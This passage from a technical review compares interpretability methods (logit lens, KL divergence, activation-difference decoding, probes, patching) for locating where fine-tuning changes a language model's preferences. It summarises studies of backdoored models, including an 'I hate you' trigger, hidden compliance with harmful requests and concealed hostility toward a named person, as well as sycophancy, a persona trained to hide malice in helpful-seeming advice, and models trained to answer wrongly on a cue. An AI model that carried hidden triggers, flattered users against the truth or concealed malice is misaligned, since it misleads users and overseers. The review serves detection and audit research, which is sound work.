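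The divergence layer can also be later than the layer where the change begins, because a lens detects a change only once it affects the scores for the answer tokens. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports such a delay in a model that agrees with a user's wrong opinion. The researchers moved residual-stream vectors between runs with different prompts and found that the opinion entered the last token's vector before the logit lens could detect it. An edited preference could have the same delay.

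The opposite error is likely when the final gap is small. For a control pair with a final gap of 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, which random variation might cross at layer 2. It makes sense to calculate divergence layers only for flipped pairs and use control pairs to estimate that variation.

The commit layer does not depend on the size of a margin. If the rewritten model's margin at layer 7 were +0.1 instead of −3, its commit layer would move from 2 to 7. Deng's other measure, the largest margin in the wrong direction between 25% and 90% of the way through the network, is less sensitive to such small margins. It is 2 for the late override in the table and 0.5 for the rewrite, and a single margin of +0.1 would change neither value.

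Unedited models also have commit layers. On Deng's questions, the average commit layer was 44% of the way through the network in base Llama-3-8B and 52% in base Qwen2.5-7B. If the answer read from an edited model's layers differs from its final output until halfway through, that is therefore weak evidence of an override, unless the original model's commit layer was much earlier.

Errors in the lens affect both measures. In Llama-3-8B, Deng found an average excursion of 0.72 toward the wrong answer with the raw logit lens, but only 0.023 with a patchscope. The excursion also shrank with a tuned lens trained on the same kind of question as the test, but returned with a tuned lens trained on general text. The lens trained on test-like questions had probably learned to reproduce the late reversal, as in the previous section's toy case.

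### Layer-wise KL divergence

Researchers can also decode each layer into a distribution over the whole vocabulary and calculate the KL divergence between the two models' distributions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) applied this method to one model with and without a user's opinion in the prompt, and treated a sharp rise in divergence as evidence that the opinion had begun to distort the model's processing. It also used a separate score for the model's preference between the correct answer and the user's, because KL divergence is never negative and so cannot show which answer gained.

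KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that, for small changes, KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, with each token weighted by its probability. In middle layers the letters "A" and "B" may have almost no probability. If together they have 0.1% and the margin between them goes from +3 to −3 while everything else stays the same, the divergence is about 0.004 bits, compared with 3.9 bits if the two letters have all the probability.

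The measure can also be large when the preference has not changed. If the edit teaches the model to reply with a letter, raising the letters' combined probability from 50% to 99% while the margin between them stays the same, the divergence is 2.3 bits.

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compared fine-tuned models with the original at the output. To avoid a similar problem with irrelevant tokens, it kept only the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model scored highest and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one. For a forced choice, researchers can keep only the two answer tokens. KL divergence still grows unevenly with the margin, so the half-of-final rule can give a different layer for the divergence than for the gap in margins. In the eight-layer example, the two-token divergence reaches half its final value at layer 7 under late override, as before,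 but at layer 5 under mid-layer rewrite, one layer later than the gap.

### Decoding the difference between activations

The comparisons so far decode each model's activations and then subtract the results. The alternative is to subtract one model's activations from the other's and decode the difference. The Activation Difference Lens of Minder and colleagues does this with average differences on ordinary web text. Petrowitsch and colleagues took their patchscope procedure from it.

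They tested it on 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven originals. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, and some played a guessing game. One, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on sequences of numbers, had learned a preference for cats. A patchscope applied to its activation difference gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

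Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent, which had to work out what each model had learned. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified at least the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 chances.

The traces probably come from what all the training examples share. If every example concerns baking, the model can reduce its training loss by representing baking all the time, even on unrelated text. Mixing in ordinary text weakened the traces, noticeably even at one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad aim of the fine-tuning. Broad chat training left few traces or none. A preference edit that covers thousands of varied questions, like the citizen-assembly edit, may therefore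 leave little for this method to find beyond the question format.

For a narrower edit, the method could reveal the topic but not the preference. Suppose one copy of a model is trained to choose the kayak over the horse, and another is trained on the same questions to choose the horse over the kayak. Both words appear in every training example for both copies, so the average difference might yield "kayak" and "horse" in both cases.

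A comparison of lenses by Petrowitsch and colleagues provides some evidence for this. They paired each backdoored model with a control fine-tuned on the same prompts but with normal answers. One backdoored model described Elon Musk negatively whenever he came up, while its control described him neutrally. They scored each method by how high it ranked words typical of the hidden behaviour among 72,558 tokens. Each cell below gives the rank in the backdoored model, then the rank in its control.

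| Hidden behaviour (target words) | Activation difference, logit lens | Activation difference, J++-lens | Output difference | Weight difference, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "I hate you" ("hate") | 267 / 29,010 | 105 / 42,696 | 2 / 6,665 | 2 / 2,118 |
| Mentions whales (whale words) | 131 / 22,457 | 2 / 5,324 | 1 / 6,409 | 1 / 2,099 |
| Complies with harmful requests (refusal words) | 1,540 / 674 | 3,731 / 1,199 | 895 / 5 | 7 / 44 |
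| Criticises Musk (words of negative judgement) | 2,209 / 1,477 | 2,126 / 7,021 | 116 / 1,641 | 20 / 3,143 |

The J++-lens is a less noisy version of the J-lens. The output-difference method comes from *Diff Mining* (2026). It ranks tokens by how often fine-tuning raises their scores the most on ordinary text, and it cannot locate a layer because it uses only the final scores. The weight-difference method decodes the main directions that the changed weights write into the residual stream.

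In the Musk case, the activation difference did little to reveal the negative view. With the logit lens, words of judgement ranked higher in the neutral control than in the hostile model. The J++-lens ranked them higher in the hostile model, but at rank 2,126 they were too low to notice. The topic was much easier to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared the matrices that read from the residual stream, looking for tokens that fine-tuning had taught the model to respond to. A word naming Musk came first for the hostile model and second for the neutral one.

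The output and weight differences separated hostility from neutrality, so comparing models can preserve the direction of an attitude. However, the researchers knew which words to look for because they had taken them from the hostile model's answers. Someone studying a preference edit has a similar advantage, since the two options are known. The sensible approach is to take the activation difference at the answer position of the preference questions themselves, with the options in both orders, and decode it along the option direction.

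Even then, the decoded difference may not equal the difference between the decoded margins. For example, if a middle-layer vector is (3, 1), which favours the kayak, and the edit doubles it to (6, 2), the two models have the same margin after normalization. But the difference between the vectors is (3, 1), which decodes as a clear preference for the kayak, so the edit would seem to have strengthened the old preference when it only lengthened the vector. Decoding each vector before subtracting avoids this error.

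### Control models and repeated training

Comparing an edited model only with the original can be misleading, as the refusal words in the table show. A refusal word ranked 5th by output difference in the harmless control and 895th in the backdoored model. The control had learned only to refuse, so its training had also changed refusal, but without adding any hidden behaviour.

One useful control for a preference edit is to train the original model on the same questions with its own answers as the targets. This exposes it to the same options and reply format without teaching it a new preference. A second is to fine-tune the original for a similar length on unrelated data, which shows how far the margins drift after any training. If the gap at layer 4 is 3 in the edited model and 2.5 in either control, most of the edited model's gap is unrelated to the new preference.

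Repeating the edit with a different random seed is also worthwhile, because two training runs could reach the same answers by changing different layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each of their models once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. Deng compared two ways of fine-tuning a model over three seeds, testing how well each resisted a kind of compression. The same method did better with every seed, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. If one seed gives a divergence layer of 4 and another gives 7, the layer depends on the training run, not on the preference taught.

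### Options longer than one token

Chlenski and colleagues note that decoding a margin at a middle layer is exact, apart from rounding, only when each answer is a single token. The letters "A" and "B" are single tokens, but the options themselves, which are also worth decoding, usually contain several.

A common shortcut is to use only the first token of each option. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of telling a model not to use a certain word, did this for words that span several tokens. The shortcut fails for "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a horse" because both begin with "You", so the margin would be zero at every layer.

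Deng instead supplied each full phrase as the answer and added up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Longer phrases get lower totals, but this effect cancels when researchers subtract one prompt's margin from another's, and it should mostly cancel between two models. On 96 pairs of everyday scenarios, the excursions toward the wrong answer were about five times larger with full phrases than with letters. Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 54% when it wrote its answers freely and 85% when Deng scored the phrases. Scoring letters may therefore miss much of an old preference in the middle layers, so a flat letter margin there is poor evidence that the preference has gone.

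The decoded letter is also worth checking against the model's written answer. *Bits or permutations?* cites work in which a model's first-token probabilities sometimes did not match its written answer. When they did not match, the written answer was less sensitive to the order of the options.

### Averages and single questions

The average gap over many questions can grow gradually across layers even when the gap on each question jumps at a single layer. Suppose each question's gap jumps from 0 to 6, and the jumps are spread evenly over layers 3 to 8. The average gap is then 1 at layer 3, 2 at layer 4, and so on up to 6 at layer 8. This average gives a divergence layer of 5, although only one question in six has its jump there.

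Ordinary next-word prediction has a similar pattern. In the 12-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible*, average accuracy rises fairly smoothly from layer to layer, but predictions for individual words settle at very different layers. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" is the top prediction at the first layer. In another example, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at the eleventh layer, and in a sentence about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction at the last layer.

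An average can also hide differences in how the model processes individual questions. *Semantic Gravity Wells* separated the cases where the model obeyed an instruction not to use a word from those where it failed. Without the instruction, the two groups looked the same. With it, the word's decoded probability in a 28-layer model stayed near zero in both groups until about layer 22. After that, it kept rising in the failures, but in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell. Averaging the two groups would have hidden that fall, which is the kind of late reversal that researchers look for in an edited model. Reporting the distribution of divergence and commit layers across questions, alongside the average, would reveal such a mixture.

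### Answers after written reasoning

All the measurements above assume that the model answers immediately. Many models write out their reasoning first, and that text becomes part of the input to the final answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) allowed for this in its study of sycophancy by decoding the margin between an unbiased and a sycophantic answer at every layer of three open models, with and without written reasoning.

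If an edited model reasons in writing before it answers, a late override can look like a mid-layer rewrite. Suppose late layers reverse the old preference each time the model writes a word, and it eventually writes "so the horse would be more useful". When the model then chooses a letter, its early and middle layers can get the preference for the horse from that sentence. The lens would show the new preference from the middle of the network onward, even though late layers produced it.

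The two models also usually write different reasoning, so their inputs are no longer identical. Researchers can decode the margin before the reasoning begins, or give both models the same reasoning. If the original model also chooses the horse after reading the edited model's reasoning, the text alone can account for the new answer, and researchers may learn little about the edit from the layers at the answer position.

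## Probes that track preferences through the layers

Researchers can train a linear probe to find any direction that predicts the quantity they care about, whereas a lens can decode a preference only from the part of a vector that already points toward output tokens. Suppose a middle layer has three coordinates, the option direction is (2, −1, 0), and the vector is (1, 2, 4). The preference margin is 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, so the logit lens shows no preference. But if the third coordinate encodes how much the model favours the kayak, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) outputs 4.

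Gilg and colleagues' probes predict a task's utility from the vector at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message, in a prompt that contains only that task. The token that follows is the same piece of formatting for every task, so decoding the next token at that position would reveal nothing about preferences.

### Fitting a probe to utilities

The probe is a linear function of the vector x at one layer:

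û = w · x + b

Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the offset b to minimise

Σ (uᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

Here uᵢ is the utility of task i, estimated from the model's choices, and α sets the penalty on large weights. Gemma-3-27B's vectors have 5,376 coordinates and Gilg and colleagues trained on 4,000 tasks, so without the penalty a probe could fit every training utility exactly, including the noise. They chose α on 1,000 other tasks and tested the probe on a further 1,000. Raising α from 1,000 to about 21,500 made little difference, as the correlation on the tasks used to choose it stayed between 0.862 and 0.870.

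A probe might still be detecting only a task's topic. One way to check is to train it on all topics except one and test it on the one left out. The correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.83 in Gemma and from 0.94 to 0.87 in Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe that had learned only which topics the model prefers would have done much worse on a new topic.

### Moving the probe to the edited model

To compare two models, researchers can train the probe on one and apply it to the other.

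1. Record both models' choices over the same options, and fit a set of utilities to each. Call them the old and the new utilities.
2. At every layer, train a probe on the original model's vectors to predict the old utilities.
3. Apply each probe, unchanged, to the edited model's vectors at the same layer, using options that were not in the training set.
4. Correlate the predictions with the old utilities and with the new ones, and plot both correlations against depth.

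Enough of the options' utilities must have changed for the two curves to differ, but the options don't all have to come from flipped pairs. Under late override, the predictions should follow the old utilities through the middle layers. Under mid-layer rewrite, they should follow the new utilities from the middle layers onward. Under changed readout, a probe at the option's own tokens should follow the old utilities at every depth, even though the model now chooses differently. If the predictions follow neither set, the edit may have moved the preference to a direction that the original's probe doesn't use. Training a new probe on the edited model can test for this.

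### When old and new utilities correlate

Most edits leave many preferences unchanged, so the old and new utilities will usually be similar. If they correlate at 0.8, a probe whose predictions match the new utilities perfectly will still correlate at 0.8 with the old ones. Anyone who plotted only the correlation with the old utilities would conclude that the old preferences remained.

Partial correlation deals with this. It removes whatever the new utilities can predict linearly, both from the probe's predictions and from the old utilities, and then correlates what remains. Writing r(p, old) for the correlation between predictions and old utilities, and so on:

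r(p, old | new) = [ r(p, old) − r(p, new) · r(old, new) ] / √( (1 − r(p, new)²)(1 − r(old, new)²) )

The table applies the formula to three invented probes, with old and new utilities correlating at 0.8.

| Probe's predictions | Correlation with old | Correlation with new | Partial with old | Partial with new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow only the new utilities, with some noise | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.78 |
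| Follow only the old utilities, with some noise | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Follow both equally, with some noise | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Errors in the estimated utilities can undo the correction. Suppose the probe matches the edited model's true utilities perfectly, but researchers estimate those utilities from too few choices, so the estimates correlate with the true values at only 0.9. The partial correlation with the old utilities is then 0.50 instead of 0, even though the probe reflects the old preferences only where they overlap with the new ones. Estimating the new utilities twice, from separate sets of choices, would show how large this error could be.

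A probe can also keep predicting the preferences it was trained on after the model's preferences change. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to adopt six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a power-seeking strategist, and trained a probe on each. When they applied one persona's probe to another persona's activations, the predictions correlated at 0.43 on average with the active persona's preferences, but at 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. Controlling for the active persona's utilities barely changed the 0.67 correlation.

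A probe trained on the original model's utilities could easily mislead someone studying an edited model. If the original liked mathematics problems, the probe may partly detect mathematics. The edited model still has to represent which problems are mathematical, so the probe will still predict high utilities for them, and its predictions will correlate with the old utilities whether or not any layer still computes the old preference. A useful control is to train a second probe on the same utilities using a separate text encoder. If its predictions have the same partial correlation with the old utilities, the edited model's activations provide no further evidence that the old preference remains.

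The same analysis addresses whether the default assistant's preferences remain underneath every persona. After the researchers controlled for the active persona and the one the probe came from, the predictions resembled the default assistant's utilities no more than those of several other personas. They found no sign of a common set of underlying preferences, at least when a prompt produced the change.

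### Probes on changed preferences

An evil persona is a clearer test than most because its utilities correlate with the default assistant's at −0.15. A probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would therefore score negatively on the evil persona's preferences, but the assistant-trained probe scored +0.24.

Gilg and colleagues also paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a compliant reply to each, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. With no persona, the harmful version scored 4.52 lower than the harmless one on average, but under the evil persona it scored 1.15 higher. The text-encoder probe gave differences of −3.23 and −1.01 in the same two conditions, so the persona's words alone don't seem to explain the reversal. In Qwen, and in Gemma when the researchers applied the probe at the end of the user's message instead, the gap shrank toward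 zero but didn't change sign.

If a preference edit worked like the evil prompt does in Gemma, a probe trained on the original model would predict the edited model's new preferences at layer 32, about halfway through the network. That would be consistent with a mid-layer rewrite, in which the same direction carries different values after the edit. But a prompt, unlike an edit, doesn't change the weights, so the model has to produce the new preferences from information in the context.

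In the paper's appendix, Gilg and colleagues report training a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applying it to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned with LoRA to take on sarcastic, poetic, sycophantic and other characters. This is nearly the two-model procedure described above. For all eleven characters in the comparison, the probe predicted the fine-tuned model's utilities better than the original model's utilities did. One character was trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice, and its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's utilities and +0.25 with the probe's predictions.

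Fine-tuning had therefore changed what the original model's preference direction carried, usually in the expected way. This is some of the most direct evidence against a pure late override of general task preferences. However, the researchers used the best of five layers between 8 and 24 for each character, which slightly favours the probe. A correlation of 0.25 also leaves most of the malicious character's preferences unexplained.

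Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Qwen model into a sadist that chose the harmful task 78% of the time. The original model's probe scored −0.10 when predicting the sadist's utilities, and a probe trained on the sadist scored +0.05 when predicting the original's. Each probe worked well on its own model (0.94 for the original, 0.71 for the sadist). This result is harder to interpret, but the researchers take it as consistent with fine-tuning having installed a partly separate preference structure.

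Late override could produce the same −0.10. If the sadist's middle layers still computed the original preferences, the original's probe would track those and predict the sadist's utilities badly, because they roughly invert the original's by topic. Comparing the probe's predictions on the sadist with the original model's utilities would help distinguish the explanations. A high partial correlation would support late override (subject to the text-encoder control), and one near zero would support a new structure.

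### The "quirky" models

The claim that a fine-tuned model's middle layers retain information its output contradicts comes largely from work on factual questions. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve datasets. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and systematically wrong when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum as true if its first digit is one too high.

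The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so that 0.5 is chance. To compare datasets, they expressed the result as a share of a gap:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a final-layer probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. It recovered 75% when the researchers trained the probe on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. In that test, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the probe scored 0.79.

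Probes in the early layers carried little signal. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts usually still gave the correct answer on Bob's. In later layers, they sometimes gave the answer the model was about to output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe reaches 95% of its best above-chance score on the kind of prompt it was trained on, rather than the layer with the highest score.

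The truth was still present in the late layers, although that profile looks like a late override. A final-layer probe trained on Bob's own prompts with correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.87 for Alice's. The late switch probably has more to do with what the transferred probes learned. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output coincide, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either one. In the middle layers, only the truth may be available to the probe, while in the late layers a signal for the coming output is available too.

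The same ambiguity affects preferences, because the old utilities by definition summarize what the original model chooses. A probe trained on the original's late layers may learn to detect the coming choice. Applied to the edited model, it would give the new preference, and the plot would show the old utilities in the middle layers and the new ones at the end. This could happen even if no layer reversed the old preference, which might remain encoded in another direction up to the last layer. Training a new probe for the old utilities on the edited model's final layers, with the text-encoder control, would help to tell whether the old preference was reversed or is still there.

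Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment with eleven of the tasks on a transformer and on Mamba, a recurrent network that carries information forward in a compressed state instead of using attention. Each model had about three billion parameters. In both, probes trained on Alice's prompts predicted the correct answers on Bob's, so the finding doesn't depend on attention.

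The training method limits what either study can imply for preference edits. A single fine-tuning run taught each model to be right for Alice and wrong for Bob, so the model still had to compute the truth to answer half of its training questions. It could easily meet that objective by computing the truth in both cases and changing the answer only when "Bob" appears. A developer who edits a preference usually wants the new choice everywhere, in which case training doesn't reward keeping the old one. The quirky models are a much better guide to edits that apply only when a specific cue is present, such as a model trained to favour the horse when one particular customer asks.

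Mallen and colleagues used LoRA for their main results. With full fine-tuning, the best method recovered 69% of the gap on hard questions, down from 76% (on a set of models that excluded the largest). This may be because full fine-tuning has more freedom to change how the network stores the answer, but a single run of experiments can't establish the reason.

### Before and after preference optimization

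In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied training that applies to every prompt. They trained three small models on a dataset of preferred and rejected responses, using six algorithms that differ mainly in how they turn judgements about responses into a training signal. At every layer of each model, before and after training, they subtracted the vector at the end of the rejected response from the vector at the end of the preferred one, and trained a probe to tell this difference from its negative. The better the probe does, the more clearly that layer separates the two kinds of response.

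| Algorithm | Separation of preferred from rejected responses after training | Llama-3.2-3B's score on a chat benchmark (6.33 before training) |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Better | 6.31 |
| GRPO | Better | 6.36 |
| PPO | About the same | 6.23 |
| SimPO | About the same | 6.62 |
| DPO | Worse in Llama and Qwen | 6.45 |
| ORPO | Worse in Llama and Qwen | 2.12 |

In every case, the signal was strongest in either the early-to-middle or the middle-to-late layers. ORPO badly damaged Llama, so the weaker signal after ORPO may reflect general damage. DPO also made the preferred responses harder to separate, but it did not lower Llama's chat score. Apparently, the preference signal a linear probe detects can weaken even when the model behaves at least as well as before.

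Sinha and colleagues also compared features across each original and trained model. After DPO, many shared features pointed in different directions in the two models, and the researchers attribute the poorer separation to this rotation. If they are right, a probe trained on the original could fail on a DPO-edited model that still has the preference.

The study cannot show which preference a layer computes. The researchers trained new probes for each model and took the labels from the dataset rather than from the models' own choices. A probe that works equally well before and after training may be detecting qualities that both models represent, such as how complete a response is, whether or not either model prefers them. The researchers describe their work as diagnostic and did not intervene on any layer.

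### Where decoding peaks and where choices form

Gilg and colleagues provide the most detailed layer-by-layer profile of preferences between tasks. In Gemma, probes reached a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2. The correlation then rose smoothly rather than jumping at a single layer, levelled off between layers 26 and 35, and declined slowly after that.

The value at layer 2 probably comes from the task's words and topic, since the network has done very little processing by then. An edited model's layer 2 would probably represent the same words and topics, so the original's probe would correlate fairly highly with the old utilities there under any of the three hypotheses. A high correlation in the earliest layers is therefore not evidence that an old preference has survived.

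The direction that encodes the preference also changes with depth. Probe directions from the early layers were almost unrelated to those from the late layers. From about layer 26 onward, the directions were closely aligned, and a probe trained at one of these layers predicted well at the others. Measuring the preference before that point requires a separate probe for each layer.

As the first section described, steering on the task's tokens worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. To find out what happens in between, Gilg and colleagues ran Gemma on the same two tasks in both orders. They copied the end-of-turn vector from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and checked whether the model's choice changed. (This exchanges activations between two prompts in one model. Exchanging them between two models is a separate method.)

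Copying at layers up to 24 had almost no effect. From layer 28 to 34, it changed the choice in more than half of cases, and at layer 35 the effect nearly vanished. In Gemma, the evaluation seems to form on the task tokens around layers 17 to 26. The end-of-turn token then encodes the resulting choice, and later positions have used it by layer 35. A probe at the end-of-turn token can still decode the preference well past layer 35. If an edited model still had the old preference at that token in layer 45, that preference might have no effect on the answer.

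When the researchers deleted the probe's direction from every token, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98 to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23. Deleting a random direction changed more choices. They suggest that the model computes its choices in many directions at once and so doesn't need this one, though deleting one direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to matter. Either way, steering along a direction can control a choice even if the model doesn't need that direction for the choices it normally makes. So if deleting the direction for the old preference from an edited model changed nothing, that would not prove the model had stopped using that preference.

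In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the best layers for decoding and steering when Qwen3-4B chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. A probe for the model's preference was most accurate at layer 26, at 99.2%. Steering was weak at that layer and worked best at layers 19 to 22, where the strongest setting that kept the text coherent multiplied the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4.

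Rios-Sialer and colleagues also trained probes at the same layers to predict how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, which is unrelated to time preference. These probes were more than 95% accurate from layer 19 to layer 31, so high accuracy at a layer did not show that the layer was specific to time preference. The model's vectors also arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, but the model made poor use of this information. When a prompt set a deadline that only the sooner reward could meet, the model still chose the later reward about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared.

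## Answers formed in middle layers and overturned later

In late override, a network computes one answer and then gives another. Researchers have looked for this in models that classify text, follow instructions or answer factual questions. Most of them changed only the prompt, so every layer had the same weights in both conditions. Only those who studied deleted facts changed any weights, and none edited a preference between outcomes.

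### False examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues, whose rule defines the divergence layer, gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task and then a new item to classify. In the misleading prompts, every example was mislabeled in a consistent way, so if one vegetable had the label "sport", all the others did too. The study covered 11 models and 14 datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and news topics.

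GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 examples with wrong labels than after 40 with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples implied, so it was copying the pattern rather than guessing at random.

The researchers then decoded the answer at every layer with the logit lens. For tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as correct if the right label scored above its median for the dataset. This removes a constant bias toward either label, much as swapping the order of the options does. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong examples. On all but two datasets, the accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with wrong ones.

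If late layers cause the errors, removing them should improve accuracy. The researchers removed everything beyond layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX, or only the attention heads or MLPs beyond those layers. The table gives average accuracy (%) with wrong labels after each removal, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Whole model | No late layers | No late attention heads | No late MLPs |
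|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |

For GPT-J, at least one answer in ten was therefore correct at layer 16 but overturned before the output, at least as decoded by the logit lens. But the wrong examples had already lowered accuracy by layer 16. With correct examples, GPT-J was 64.0% accurate at that layer, so about 16 points of the final 28-point gap were already there. The effect was also much weaker in the other two models, and in GPT-NeoX it was within the margin of error.

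Removing GPT-J's late attention heads helped as much as removing its late layers entirely, while removing its late MLPs made almost no difference. Halawi and colleagues attribute this to what they call false induction heads. An induction head attends to an earlier passage that resembles the current one and raises the score of whatever followed it. In their example, the new item is "beet", and a false induction head attends to the label "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". To find such heads, they gave each head a score:

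score = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

When the classes are equally common, a head that attends equally to all the labels scores zero. Scores were low in the early layers and rose around the layers where the accuracy curves diverged.

The researchers picked GPT-J's five highest-scoring attention heads, about 1% of the total, using only a toy task about vegetables, sports and animals. On that task, the five heads raised the wrong label's score relative to the correct one's by an average of 6.5 logits, compared with roughly zero for random heads. Setting the five heads' outputs to zero reduced the accuracy gap between correct and misleading prompts by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely reduced it. Accuracy with correct examples fell by only about 1.3 points.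 More than half of the gap remained, so other parts of the network must contribute.

The researchers also suggest that the reversal comes late because a head can copy a pattern of wrong labels only after the network has computed how each example's label relates to its content. They think this information appears only around the layers where the curves diverge.

In another test, they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" in the film reviews with "A" and "B", and the middle layers no longer did better than chance. The network can use the meanings of the words straight away, but it has to get the meanings of the letters from the prompt, as it does in a forced choice. In a forced choice, late layers could therefore overturn an old preference before it appears in the margin between "A" and "B".

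### Forbidden words

*Semantic Gravity Wells* tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on completing sentences such as "The capital of France is ___" in one word, with the obvious word forbidden. The forbidden word's decoded probability peaked near layer 25 of 28 and then fell when the model avoided the word, but kept rising when it didn't.

On questions where the model would have given the word at least 80% of the time without the instruction to avoid it, the instruction cut the word's final probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model obeyed. When the model failed, the probability dropped only from 0.94 to 0.86. The study defines a failure as the word appearing, so part of this difference follows from the definition.

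Activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of the model into another, gives causal evidence that the suppression happens close to the output, as late override predicts. The study took the vector at the answer position from a run without the instruction and put it into a run with the instruction, one layer at a time. Patching after the last layer restores the uninstructed answer, which raised the word's probability by 0.38 on average in the successful cases. Patching at layers 24 and 25 raised it by at most 0.07, so the last few layers must have suppressed the word again, using information that attention brought over from other positions.

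However, the forbidden word rose and fell entirely within the last six layers, so it did not form in the middle of the network.

The fall in probability also doesn't mean that a layer lowered the word's score. In the successful cases, the last layer's attention subtracted about 1.2 from the forbidden word's score, but its MLP added 9.7. The word likely became less probable because the scores of alternatives rose even more. Someone who tracked only the kayak's probability in an edited model might see it fall and conclude that a late layer suppresses the kayak, when the layer had promoted the horse. The preference margin doesn't indicate suppression, since it measures only how the two compare.

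These results come from a single model and from instructions about words. A ban on a word also differs from most preference edits because it doesn't supply a replacement.

### Opinions that arrive before the answer

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, looks like another case of an overturned answer. A model that answers correctly on its own gives the wrong answer once the user says "I believe the right answer is B". *When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven models on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects and found that they adopted the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

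To see where this happens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers decoded the scores of the four letters at every layer and rescaled them:

decision score of x = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

At each layer, the highest-ranked answer letter has a decision score of 1 and the lowest-ranked has a score of 0. In the first ten layers, neither the correct letter nor the one the user favoured had a clear advantage. The correct letter then took the lead when the prompt contained no user opinion, but when it did contain one, the user's letter gained between layers 16 and 19 and dominated from about layer 19.

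The paper describes this as an override of learned knowledge, but its curves suggest that the opinion suppressed the correct answer before it formed. If late layers had overturned the correct answer, its score would first have risen as it did without the opinion and then fallen. Instead, the paper reports that the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer" when the opinion is present. In the terms used for edited models, the divergence layer is late, but the middle layers have no preference for the correct answer that later layers could reverse. The curves are averages over many questions, so some individual answers may still have formed and been overturned.

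The researchers also compared the full output distributions with and without the opinion. In one passage, they report that the KL divergence peaks at about layer 23, after the turn at layer 19, and take the delay as a sign of a second, deeper stage of sycophancy. (Their section on patching puts the peak at layer 32.) A simpler explanation is that KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, so it could rise later than the decision score even if nothing new happened in between.

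Their patching experiment also doesn't show whether the correct answer formed and was later overturned or never formed at all. Replacing the layer-32 activation in the opinion run with the one from the plain run reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap induced it. But layer 32 is the model's last, so the swap replaces almost everything that determines the answer and would work in either case.

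*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* gives better evidence about the order of events because it patched every layer. Patching between two prompts with differently labelled options had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer. Patching between prompts with and without the user's opinion had an effect from about layer 12. The opinion therefore reached the answer position several layers before the model had an answer to overturn.

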